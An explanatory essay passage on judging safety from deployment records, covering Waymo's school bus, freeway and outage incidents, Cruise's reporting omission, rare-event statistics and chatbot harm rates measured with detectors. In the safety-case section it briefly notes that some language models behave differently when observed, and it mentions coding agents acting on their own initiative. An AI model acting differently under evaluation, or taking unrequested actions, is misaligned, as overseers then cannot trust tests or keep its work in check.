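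A company that tests in heavy traffic and trains its drivers to take over early will have more disengagements than one that tests on quiet roads and tells its drivers to wait, though the first company's software may be better. California's disengagement reports also leave out simulations and tests on private roads or in other states. In 2026 California adopted rules that extend safety reporting beyond disengagements, so comparisons of earlier and later reports will have to account for the change.

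### Testing one claim against an "evaluation contract"

Lin and colleagues argue that people often use compliance data as if it were designed for comparison. They propose an "evaluation contract", a statement of what must be true before deployment data can support a comparison. It covers the event, the exposure, the conditions, how cases enter the record, and who controls the data and the choice of benchmark.

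Waymo made a suitable claim to test in late 2025, after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company updated its software and said it believed the cars now did better than human drivers in these situations. The public evidence for that claim looks like this:

| What the contract asks for | What is public |
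|---|---|
| An event that represents the ability in question | Passing a stopped school bus is a clear event, but Waymo's recall report counts police citations while the Austin school district counts violations |
| The exposure | "Thousands" of school bus encounters a week, with no exact number |
| The conditions | No list of cities, streets or dates |
| How cases enter the record | Waymo's own monitoring, police citations, and cameras on some buses |
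| Who controls the data and the benchmark | Waymo, which reviewed human rates but did not publish them in its recall report |

The exposure figure comes from Carrier Management (2026), which quotes Waymo. Without a definition of "encounter", we can't use it to calculate a rate. Suppose the cars meet 2,000 school buses a week and illegally pass 2, or 1 in 1,000. If only 200 of those buses had stopped for children, the cars illegally passed 1 in 100 of the stopped buses.

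The claim therefore fails the test when it rests on public data, though it could still be true. Human drivers often pass stopped school buses, and Waymo may have good internal figures. The contract also doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be. The contract is more useful as a list of evidence to request from the company.

Lin and colleagues recognize that the company with the best data usually has the strongest interest in the result. They recommend openness about methods, outside audits and controlled access to the data. They want companies to plan these measures before release because some data cannot be recovered later. The missing mileage in NHTSA's Autosteer study is an example.

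### What the school bus incidents proved

One incident is enough to disprove a claim that something never happens, even without knowing the rate. An incident can also show how a system fails, which a crash rate cannot.

Media reports prompted NHTSA to open its first school bus investigation in October 2025, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The Standing General Order collects reports of crashes, so it could not have revealed a car passing a school bus without hitting anything.

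Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo found the first known case through its monitoring on 22 September. The company decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it on every affected car between 5 and 17 November.

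The recall report lists 12 citations and no collisions. Those are few events for estimating a rate, but Waymo did not need a rate to establish the defect. All 3,067 cars ran the same software, so the company gave the share with the defect as 100 percent. Two more Waymo recalls in 2026 also describe a behaviour rather than a rate. NHTSA warned in one that the cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, and in the other that they might enter closed construction zones on freeways.

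Rates can still matter in deciding what to do about a defect. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall. The Austin school district had a different priority and asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. In an email to Waymo on 24 November, NHTSA cited the district's letter about 19 incidents and asked whether the company would do so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

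The incidents continued after the fix, and at least one seems to have had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published these preliminary findings in March.

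In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further investigation, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. This does not show that the fix did nothing or made matters worse, because the count does not account for how much driving took place before and after the fix. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before then.

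Suppose that NHTSA's count covers four times as many encounters with stopped buses after the fix as before it, and that 60 percent of the incidents came after the fix. For every 40 incidents before the fix, there would be 60 after it, but over four times as many encounters. That is equivalent to 15 incidents over the original number of encounters, so the incident rate would have fallen by 62.5 percent.

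A lower rate would not end the investigation, because NHTSA is asking whether the remedy worked and what caused the later incidents. The fix was incomplete if the same fault caused even one of them, but if remote workers caused them, Waymo needs to change something else. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March 2026. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

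### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that she got out of a queued car and crossed quickly from between two vehicles. The Waymo was travelling at 17 miles per hour and braked before it hit her. She had minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 miles per hour, but a 15 mile-per-hour zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

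The crash shows that a Waymo can hit a child, but it is almost no evidence of how often this happens. Its value as evidence is that it raises questions about how the cars behave near schools. NHTSA opened an investigation on the basis of this one crash report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time, with children and double-parked vehicles around. The NTSB's preliminary findings did not give a probable cause.

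After one of its robotaxis struck a girl outside an elementary school, Waymo said the car had slowed to under 6 miles per hour before impact, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Waymo also said a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. The Robot Report points out that this is hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

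Even if both numbers are right, they may not resolve NHTSA's question, because comparing how quickly two drivers brake does not show whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly to begin with. A rough calculation suggests that if the car had been going 15 miles per hour and had braked just as hard from the same point, it would have stopped before reaching the girl. With steady braking, the distance a car needs is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 miles per hour therefore takes the same distance as stopping from about 16, because 17² − 6² is 253 and the square root of 253 is about 15.9.

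The car was within the speed limit, and the calculation doesn't account for the fact that a slower car would have reached that point later. But an investigation can draw this kind of lesson from one crash, while Waymo's overall record can't provide it, however good that record is.

### Why bad news can count for more than good news

Incidents can also be evidence about a rate, and a few of them can damage a claim much more than a clean record of the same length can support it. Suppose a company claims that its cars cause one death per 100 million miles, and the fleet has driven 20 million miles. If the claim is true, the expected number of deaths is 0.2. The Poisson distribution gives these probabilities:

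| True rate per 100 million miles | Chance of no deaths in 20 million miles | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1, as claimed | 82 percent | 1.8 percent |
| 5 | 37 percent | 26 percent |
| 10 | 14 percent | 59 percent |

A record of no deaths in 20 million miles is consistent with the claimed death rate, but a fleet with five times that rate would also have no deaths over that distance more than a third of the time. By the rule of three, the record rules out only rates above 15 deaths per 100 million miles, at 95% confidence. But two deaths over the same distance would be very surprising if the claim were true.

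An evaluator can use the table to update a prior. Suppose the evaluator is 90 percent confident in the claimed rate and assigns the other 10 percent to a rate five times as high. Confidence in the claim rises to 95 percent after 20 million miles without a death, but falls to 37 percent if there are two or more deaths over that distance.

The imbalance exists because the claimed event is so rare. Almost everyone expected a clean record over that distance, so it provides little information. For a common event, such as a scraped bumper, an unusually low count can be as informative as an unusually high one. Two deaths would make a rate of one per 100 million hard to believe, provided they were counted by the same criteria as the claim, but they would not prove that the true rate is five per 100 million.

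The 1.8 percent figure applies only if the evaluator chose the fleet, the distance and the type of event before looking. People usually notice a cluster first and calculate its probability afterwards. Suppose a fleet drives 20 million miles in each of ten cities, and reporters watch for five kinds of serious event, each with a true rate of one per 100 million miles. That makes 50 chances for a cluster. The probability that at least one city has two or more events of the same kind is 1 − 0.9825⁵⁰, or about 59 percent. A reporter who found such a cluster and quoted the 1.8 percent figure would greatly overstate the evidence.

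A fairer method is to treat the cluster as a reason to investigate, then count only the events that happen after it. An investigator can also look for a shared cause. The school bus incidents first drew attention as a cluster, but once Waymo's engineers traced them to the August software, chance was no longer a plausible explanation.

### When the company holds the evidence

All these uses of an incident depend on knowing what happened. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and the car was supposed to move out of traffic after a side impact.

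Cruise's first reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order left out the dragging. Its staff knew about it when they met regulators the next day, but they relied on a video to show it and did not bring it up themselves. California's DMV said it saw footage only up to the first stop. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that a poor internet connection had interfered with the video at some of the meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators more than a deliberate plan to deceive.

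The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and in November the company recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a collision. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report.

Omitting the dragging from the first reports would not have changed a crash rate, because the crash would have counted as one injury crash involving a Cruise car either way. But those reports described only a woman thrown by another driver into the path of a car that then stopped. They left out the 20 feet that the car dragged her, which was the only part of the crash that showed the defect.

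Companies also write the crash descriptions, so they can shape the record without hiding anything. Jang examined 26 crashes in which the location of the damage indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. A language model given only the companies' descriptions, and told to judge by the points of contact, identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in 7 of them. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep parts of a description confidential.

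When NHTSA renewed the order in 2026, some commenters wanted independent verification of the reports. NHTSA replied that this would delay urgent information, and that it already checks for missing incidents using police reports, news stories and complaints. In Austin, there was also a record that Waymo did not control. The school bus that a Waymo passed on 12 January had its own cameras, which film vehicles passing while the stop arm is out.

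## Whether a good record carries over to new software, places and scale

Every forecast from a record assumes that future use will resemble past use. A ladder that has held one painter a thousand times will probably hold her tomorrow, but those climbs are weak evidence that it would hold two people. A driverless fleet changes far more than a ladder does, because engineers revise its software and the company adds cars and sends them to new cities and new kinds of road.

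Waymo's low injury rate has carried over well to surface streets in new cities. Its good record did not carry over to closed freeway lanes, which its cars kept entering after a software fix, or to a power cut across a third of San Francisco. No single software release is used for enough miles for anyone to judge its death rate from its own record.

### What one software release can show

Suppose that a release stays in use for eight weeks. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that the fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so the release would cover about 32 million miles. If nobody died, the upper limit on its death rate by the rule of three would still be about 9.4 per 100 million miles, more than eight times the human rate in the RAND report.

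Eight weeks of driving can show much more about injuries. Over 32 million miles, Waymo would have about 21 injury crashes at its average rate so far, compared with about 121 at its human benchmark rate. The 95 percent interval for the reduction would be 73 to 89 percent, which would be enough to confirm that the release has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

A release only slightly worse than the one before would be harder to detect. If injury crashes became a quarter more frequent, the expected number would rise from 21 to 27. But a count of 27 or more would occur about one time in seven even if the crash rate had not changed.

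Outsiders can't make this comparison, because the public crash reports barely distinguish between releases. In the study of liability pricing, Jang found only three version labels among 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026, and about 99 percent of the crashes had the same label. Waymo introduced and fixed its school bus fault within those months, so the faulty software must mostly share a label with the software before and after it.

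### Pooling old and new software

Researchers therefore usually pool data from different software releases. Waymo combines all its driverless miles because dividing them would make the estimates less precise, and because recent driving already carries the most weight as the fleet grows. It also notes that studies of automatic braking combine cars from several manufacturers.

Engineering practice is also an argument for pooling records across software versions. Most updates leave most of the software unchanged, and developers can test each one against situations that earlier versions handled. If an update changes only how a car pulls up to the kerb, earlier versions' record at intersections should still count.

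The comparison with automatic braking is less convincing, because the braking studies estimate the average effect of a technology already on the road, not whether the next version will be safe. Waymo itself assesses the safety of a new release separately, by testing it beforehand.

The school bus fault shows how pooling miles across software releases can mislead. According to NHTSA's recall file, the fault was in the release of 20 August 2025 and every later one until 5 November. Miles driven before 20 August could not reveal it because it did not yet exist, and it did not show up in crash counts afterwards either.

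A compromise is to count old miles at a discount. If the current release has driven m miles, earlier releases drove M, and each old mile counts for a fraction w of a new one, the effective distance is m + wM. Suppose that the current release has driven 32 million miles and earlier ones 240 million, all without a death:

| Weight given to each old mile | Effective miles | Highest death rate consistent with the record, per 100 million miles |
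|---|---|---|
| 1 | 272 million | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 152 million | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 92 million | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 56 million | 5.4 |
| 0 | 32 million | 9.4 |

Only the first row comes close to the human rate, and nobody has a formula for choosing the weight. Discounting also limits how much evidence a company can accumulate. If every release drives 32 million miles and each update reduces the value of all earlier miles by 20 percent, the effective distance can never exceed 32 / (1 − 0.8), or 160 million miles, however long the company drives. Each update would have to preserve at least 88 percent of the earlier evidence for the total to reach the 275 million miles that RAND's test requires.

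A single weight is also a crude description of how software fails, because most updates may be harmless while a few are dangerous. Suppose a fleet normally has 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, but one release in 50 has a fault that raises the rate to 5. The average rate is then 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 5, or about 0.3, which is about 50% higher than normal.

An evaluator has to count releases instead of miles to estimate how often bad releases occur. Forty sound releases in a row would show, at 95 percent confidence, only that at most about 7 percent of releases are bad. The old record is still useful, but mainly as evidence about how well the company checks its software.

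### New cities

Atlanta is Waymo's best example of a record that carried over. In 5.4 million miles there through March 2026, Waymo had 86 percent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, close to the 82 percent across all its cities. This result tests whether the record carries over, because anyone could have predicted it from the other cities. The absence of serious crashes in Atlanta is much weaker evidence. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none 30 percent of the time.

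However, Waymo acknowledges that none of these cities gets much snow, so its crash data and human benchmark don't cover driving in snow.

Minor crashes seem to vary more between cities than injuries do. Jang calculated Waymo's rate for all federally reported crashes in four cities, but had to estimate how far the cars had driven in each. The estimate divided the miles according to each city's share of Waymo's driving up to the end of 2025, which gives too few miles to cities where the service grew quickly. It gave Austin 7.3 million miles for eleven months, although Waymo's figures imply that its cars drove about 10 million there in the first half of 2026 alone. Dividing the same total by each city's share of the driving in those six months gives a different picture:

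| City | Crashes per million miles, as Jang calculated | With miles divided by 2026 shares |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Phoenix | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Los Angeles | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Austin | 10.2 | 5.7 |

With the second set of shares, the highest rate falls from 3.5 times the lowest to about 1.5 times. This correction is rough, but it suggests that much of the apparent difference between cities came from the mileage estimates.

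An insurer has to set a price for a fleet in a new city before the fleet has driven there. Jang's method uses data from cities that resemble the new one in their road layout, pedestrian traffic and history of human crashes. Its forecast for Denver relies mostly on Austin and Phoenix, and its forecast for Boston relies mostly on San Francisco.

The resulting intervals are very wide, from 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles in Denver and from 0.05 to 11.3 in Miami. The middle estimates are also too low, at around 1 compared with the fleet's actual average of 5.6, because the formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version. In Jang's model, the version nearly all the cars were using multiplies the crash rate by about six. The omission probably also makes the intervals too wide, since the model can't fully separate that version's effect from the general crash rate.

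Jang also hid each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. Predictions that assumed the same crash rate everywhere were far worse than those that let the rate vary by city, though most of the difference came from Phoenix, where the mileage is doubtful. Giving more weight to data from similar cities did no better than assuming in advance that all cities were equally similar. Jang calculates that detecting an advantage reliably would take about a dozen cities, so there is little evidence yet that the method picks the right cities to learn from.

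### The move to freeways

A new kind of road can be a bigger change than a new city. Waymo had driven on California freeways for years before it offered the public rides on them in November 2025. Problems arose the following spring, and California banned Waymo from freeways (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes Waymo's account of the incidents. In April 2026, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

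Waymo paused its freeway service, updated the software from 16 June and later resumed. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then withdrew from freeways in its other markets. A new recall covers 4,488 cars, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways.

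Waymo says nobody was hurt and no car hit anything in these incidents, so even a separate crash rate for freeways would not have shown the problem. The excellent record on surface streets did not predict it either. Jang had listed construction zones and emergency vehicles among the risks that the similarity measure might miss, because it learns from human crashes.

The incidents show that the June fix was incomplete, but not how often Waymo's cars make this mistake, because the company has not published separate freeway mileage. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents", although three of its cars had entered the same closure on Route 101 on 5 November.

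### Failures that a whole fleet shares

Cars in a fleet may share maps, charging depots and remote staff as well as software, so their errors may not be independent. If seven cars misread the same set of cones, their errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven.

The clearest case is the power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The company had adopted this procedure early on, and it had worked in smaller outages. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on 20 December. But so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed and cars waited in the road.

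During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's robotaxis stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, according to city officials cited in Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Fire engines and buses got stuck behind the cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline, and that staff or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars. Waymo said in March that it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide.

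A hypothetical example shows why success in small outages was a poor guide to large ones. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help once an hour, and each request takes an operator one minute. That is about 17 requests a minute, which 20 operators can handle. If a small outage triples the requests from 50 of the cars, the total rises to about 18 a minute, and the operators can still keep up. If a large outage triples the requests from every car, 50 arrive each minute and the operators can answer only 20. After ten minutes, more than 200 cars would be waiting.

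The jam may have been worse than a shortage of operators alone would cause. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first. He suspects that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests are inadequate, which could make delays compound. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the jam looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Testing one car at a time would not have revealed such a management failure.

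Waymo has since given its cars more information about regional outages. But another shared weakness appeared in July 2026. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the holiday.

Counting such events as independent overstates the evidence. If 7,000 crossings without a crash were independent tests, the rule of three would rule out a crash rate above about 1 in 2,300. But they all took place in one city on one day, with the same software. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size. For n observations from one group, it is

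n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a group are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. If ρ were only 0.01, the 7,000 crossings would be worth about 99 independent ones, and the limit would be about 1 in 33. Nobody knows the true value of ρ, but even a small one matters when a group is this large.

Deployment data is much weaker evidence about rare disasters that could affect every car at once than about the crashes in Waymo's injury figures, most of which happen one at a time and involve different people. By the rule of three, five years without such a disaster would rule out only a rate above 0.6 a year, whether the fleet had ten cars or ten thousand. Operating in more cities provides more experience of local events such as power cuts, but not of a bad update that reaches every car on the same night, which could do more harm in a larger fleet.

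### Where field data fit in a safety case

Developers can't wait for the road to answer all these questions, so they also make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a broad claim, such as "this car poses no unreasonable risk on these roads". The developer then divides the claim into specific hazards, sets a standard for each and supplies evidence that the system meets it. For closed freeway lanes, the evidence might look like this:

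| Evidence | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Design analysis | What the car does if its map doesn't show the closure | Faults in how engineers carried out the design |
| Simulation | How the software handles thousands of arrangements of cones | Arrangements that nobody thought to include |
| Scenario tests on a closed track | Whether real sensors and brakes perform as the simulation predicts | Situations too rare or costly to stage |
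| Field records | Whether the cars enter closed lanes in real traffic | Faults in the next release, and any situation the cars have not yet met |

The sources can correct one another. If a car enters a closed lane on the road, engineers can add that layout to the simulation and test every later release against it. Such tests are useful only if the system behaves the same way in testing as in deployment. That assumption is more likely to hold for cars than for language models, some of which behave differently when observed.

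Waymo says it uses its safety case to decide whether a release is "safe enough" before deployment, and uses crash comparisons as validation afterward. Good results give it more confidence that the same process will work in new areas.

That is a sensible use of the data, but the bad results must count too. The injury record suggests the process is good at preventing ordinary crashes, including in a new city. But the process also let through the school bus fault, the original freeway fault and a freeway fix that didn't fully work. Those failures hardly affect Waymo's crash rate, but they are evidence about how well the company judges its own software in unusual situations.

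Regulators also have to rely on more than mileage. Under rules that California approved in April 2026, a company must complete 50,000 test miles in each phase before it can deploy ordinary-sized driverless vehicles (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash would rule out only injury-crash rates above 60 per million miles, about 16 times Waymo's human benchmark.

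California now wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. Another hundred million miles on city streets would not provide that proof, and Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists in the cars.

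## Language models and AI agents in use

Waymo's injury record depends on counts of miles and crashes and on the crash rate of human drivers. Chatbots have no unit of use as clear as a mile, their harms usually happen outside the conversation, and almost nobody has measured how people would do in their place.

Developers have enormous logs of real use and have started to publish rates from them. These rates are reasonable evidence that one model behaves better than the last. They are much weaker evidence of how often rare events happen, because a detector's false positives can easily outnumber the real cases. They also can't show how much harm a model causes.

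### Exposure, events and benchmarks

A chatbot's exposure can be measured in users, conversations or messages, and the choice changes the result. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates for both users and messages. In a given week, about 0.15 percent of active users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so the first problem was about twice as common as the second. Among messages, the rates were 0.05 and 0.01 percent, a fivefold difference. The definitions explain some of the change in ratio, since the message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs.

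An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task in many steps. Its exposure can be measured in tasks or actions. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful and a task takes 300 actions, about 3 percent of tasks include a harmful action, which sounds far more alarming even though both rates describe the same agent.

An AI agent's failures are harder to define than crashes. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 real sessions between software developers and coding agents. It counts a failure only if the developer objects in the conversation, so it misses cases where the developer deletes the agent's work without comment. It also leaves out anything the agent did on its own initiative. That is reasonable for a study of how well agents follow instructions, but unrequested actions are among the failures that matter most for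 safety.

The benchmark is the weakest part, because nobody knows how often friends, doctors or search engines respond badly to the messages people send to chatbots. Experts also don't always agree on what a bad response is. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge its models' replies agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. Developers therefore mostly compare a model with its predecessor.

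### What incident databases can add

The two best-known public collections of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, rely on news reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that such databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any of the listed companies it studied except Alphabet. A company with hundreds of millions of users and constant press coverage would probably rank near the top even if its models were unusually safe.

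The school bus reports were valuable because engineers could trace the cause. AI incident databases rarely allow this, because they lack activity logs, system details and information about the tools an agent used, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to calculate a rate from such reports. They asked how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in US conversations where people sought support for them.

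The databases gave very different counts. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but those 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases because some summarized whole groups of conversations. The OECD monitor had 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, which fell to 1 and 4 cases after the researchers removed duplicates and general reports.

They then estimated exposure separately. They applied OpenAI's 0.15 percent figure to all US chatbot users, whom they estimated at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They also used OpenAI's results to estimate that 60 percent of replies were bad until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent after that.

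| US conversations about suicide or self-harm | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All such conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad reply | 60 percent | 33 percent |

The total number of bad replies rose, but the rate per conversation fell by about 45 percent. From the total alone, chatbots would have seemed to be getting more dangerous. Allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, Mengesha and colleagues give a 59 percent probability that exposure rose while the rate fell.

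The totals are probably too high because the shares of bad replies come from OpenAI's results on "challenging" conversations, and OpenAI warns that error rates on these deliberately difficult tests do not represent average traffic. If the true shares were a tenth as large throughout, there would have been 240,000 bad conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025. The 45 percent fall would be the same, so the trend is better supported than the totals, but it still depends on the assumption that other companies' chatbots improved at the same time as OpenAI's.

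### Rates from one company's traffic

Mengesha and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 850 million in December 2025. At that scale, OpenAI's October rates would mean that about 600,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.3 million show explicit signs of suicidal planning. These figures don't measure ChatGPT's effect on its users, many of whom would have had the same symptoms without it.

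OpenAI also reported how much an update to its GPT-5 model had reduced replies that fell short of its own guidelines:

| | Weekly users showing signs | Fall in bad replies in real traffic | Fall in failures on automated tests | Fall in bad replies compared with the older GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07 percent | 65 percent | 89 percent | 39 percent |
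| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15 percent | 65 percent | 61 percent | 52 percent |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15 percent | 80 percent | 94 percent | 42 percent |

The figures in the automated tests column are calculated from OpenAI's pass rates. On psychosis and mania, for example, the pass rate rose from 27 to 92 percent, so failures fell from 73 to 8 percent. For two of the three problems, the improvement was larger in the tests than OpenAI saw in real traffic, which is a good reason to measure real traffic.

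A 65 percent reduction could mean a fall from 10 percent of replies to 3.5 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent. The announcement doesn't give the rates in real traffic, so it is evidence that the new version is better than the old one, but not that the rate of bad replies is below any particular limit.

### When false alarms outnumber real cases

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of conversations, so developers use automated detectors. A detector's sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations it does not flag.

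Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, and a detector with 99 percent sensitivity and 99.9 percent specificity checks 10 million of them. It finds 99 of the 100 real cases, but it also wrongly flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless conversations. Only about 1 percent of the roughly 10,100 flagged conversations contain the behaviour.

Anyone who treated the alarms as a count of real cases would report a rate 100 times too high. The reported rate would also depend almost entirely on the specificity:

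| Specificity | Real cases found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Apparent rate per 100,000 (true rate 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.8 percent | 99 | 20,000 | 0.5 percent | 201 |
| 99.9 percent | 99 | 10,000 | 1 percent | 101 |
| 99.99 percent | 99 | 1,000 | 9 percent | 11 |
| 99.999 percent | 99 | 100 | 50 percent | 2 |

If a change to the detector lowered its specificity from 99.9 to 99.8 percent, the apparent rate would double even though the model behaved as before.

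An analyst who knows how accurate the detector is can correct for this:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the correct specificity of 99.9 percent, the formula returns exactly 1 per 100,000. If the analyst mistakenly uses 99.901 percent, the answer doubles to 2 per 100,000, and with 99.899 percent it falls slightly below zero. Measuring specificity to within a thousandth of a percentage point would take about 38 million conversations that people had already checked and found harmless.

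Having people read a random sample of the alarms is much easier. If they read 1,000 of the 10,100, they would find about 10 real cases, which suggests about 100 among all the alarms, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 50 to 185. This corrects the count for false alarms but not for cases the detector missed. Those matter too, since OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that when the company's systems fail to block harmful content, it is usually because the detector underestimated how serious the content was. In the example, reviewers would have to search almost 10 million unflagged conversations to find the one missed case.

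OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote and compares it to testing for a rare disease. It estimates that 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector with 99.99 percent specificity would flag that share even if no messages showed real signs. The announcement doesn't give the detector's specificity or say how many flagged messages people checked, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 0.01 percent is error. OpenAI says its estimates may change materially.

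False alarms distort comparisons over time less, as long as the detector stays the same. A constant number of them would still make an improvement look smaller than it was. Suppose real bad replies fell from 100 to 20, and the detector added 23 false alarms each time. The count would fall from 123 to 43, or 65 percent, when the true reduction was 80 percent.

### Deaths that would have happened anyway

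Even a perfect count of harmful conversations would not show how many people those conversations harmed. Suicide is the clearest example, because it is common enough that many chatbot users will die by it whatever the chatbot does.

WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021. The age-adjusted global rate was 8.9 per 100,000, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). At that rate, about 89,000 of a billion people would die by suicide each year, or 1,700 a week. The number among a chatbot's users would depend on their ages and where they live.

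If a billion people used a chatbot every week, most of those who died would have used it in their last week or so, and some would have told it how they felt. Reporters could find hundreds of such cases even if the chatbot had no effect or had saved more people than it harmed.

A short list of cases would not be reassuring either, because most conversations never become public. If chatbots raised the suicide rate by 1 percent, 890 more of the billion users would die by suicide each year. That would be hard to see in national statistics, since the global rate fell by about as much between 2019 and 2021, from 9.0 to 8.9 per 100,000 people.

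A single transcript can prove that a chatbot encouraged someone to harm themselves. That is a serious failure whatever happened next, and it may justify a fix or a lawsuit. But a transcript alone rarely shows what the person would have done without the chatbot.

A randomized trial could answer that question for the whole group. A company could give a new safeguard to a random half of its users first and compare the two halves. Detecting a 20 percent reduction in suicides, with 95 percent confidence and 80 percent power, would take about 4 million people in each group for a year. The largest chatbots have enough users, but researchers would need to link accounts to death records, which raises privacy problems. A trial that measured more common outcomes, such as emergency visits or scores on a standard questionnaire, would need far fewer people.

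Where a trial isn't possible, researchers could study a safeguard that reached one country or age group before another and compare how outcomes changed in each. NHTSA could have used this method, called difference-in-differences, for Autosteer.

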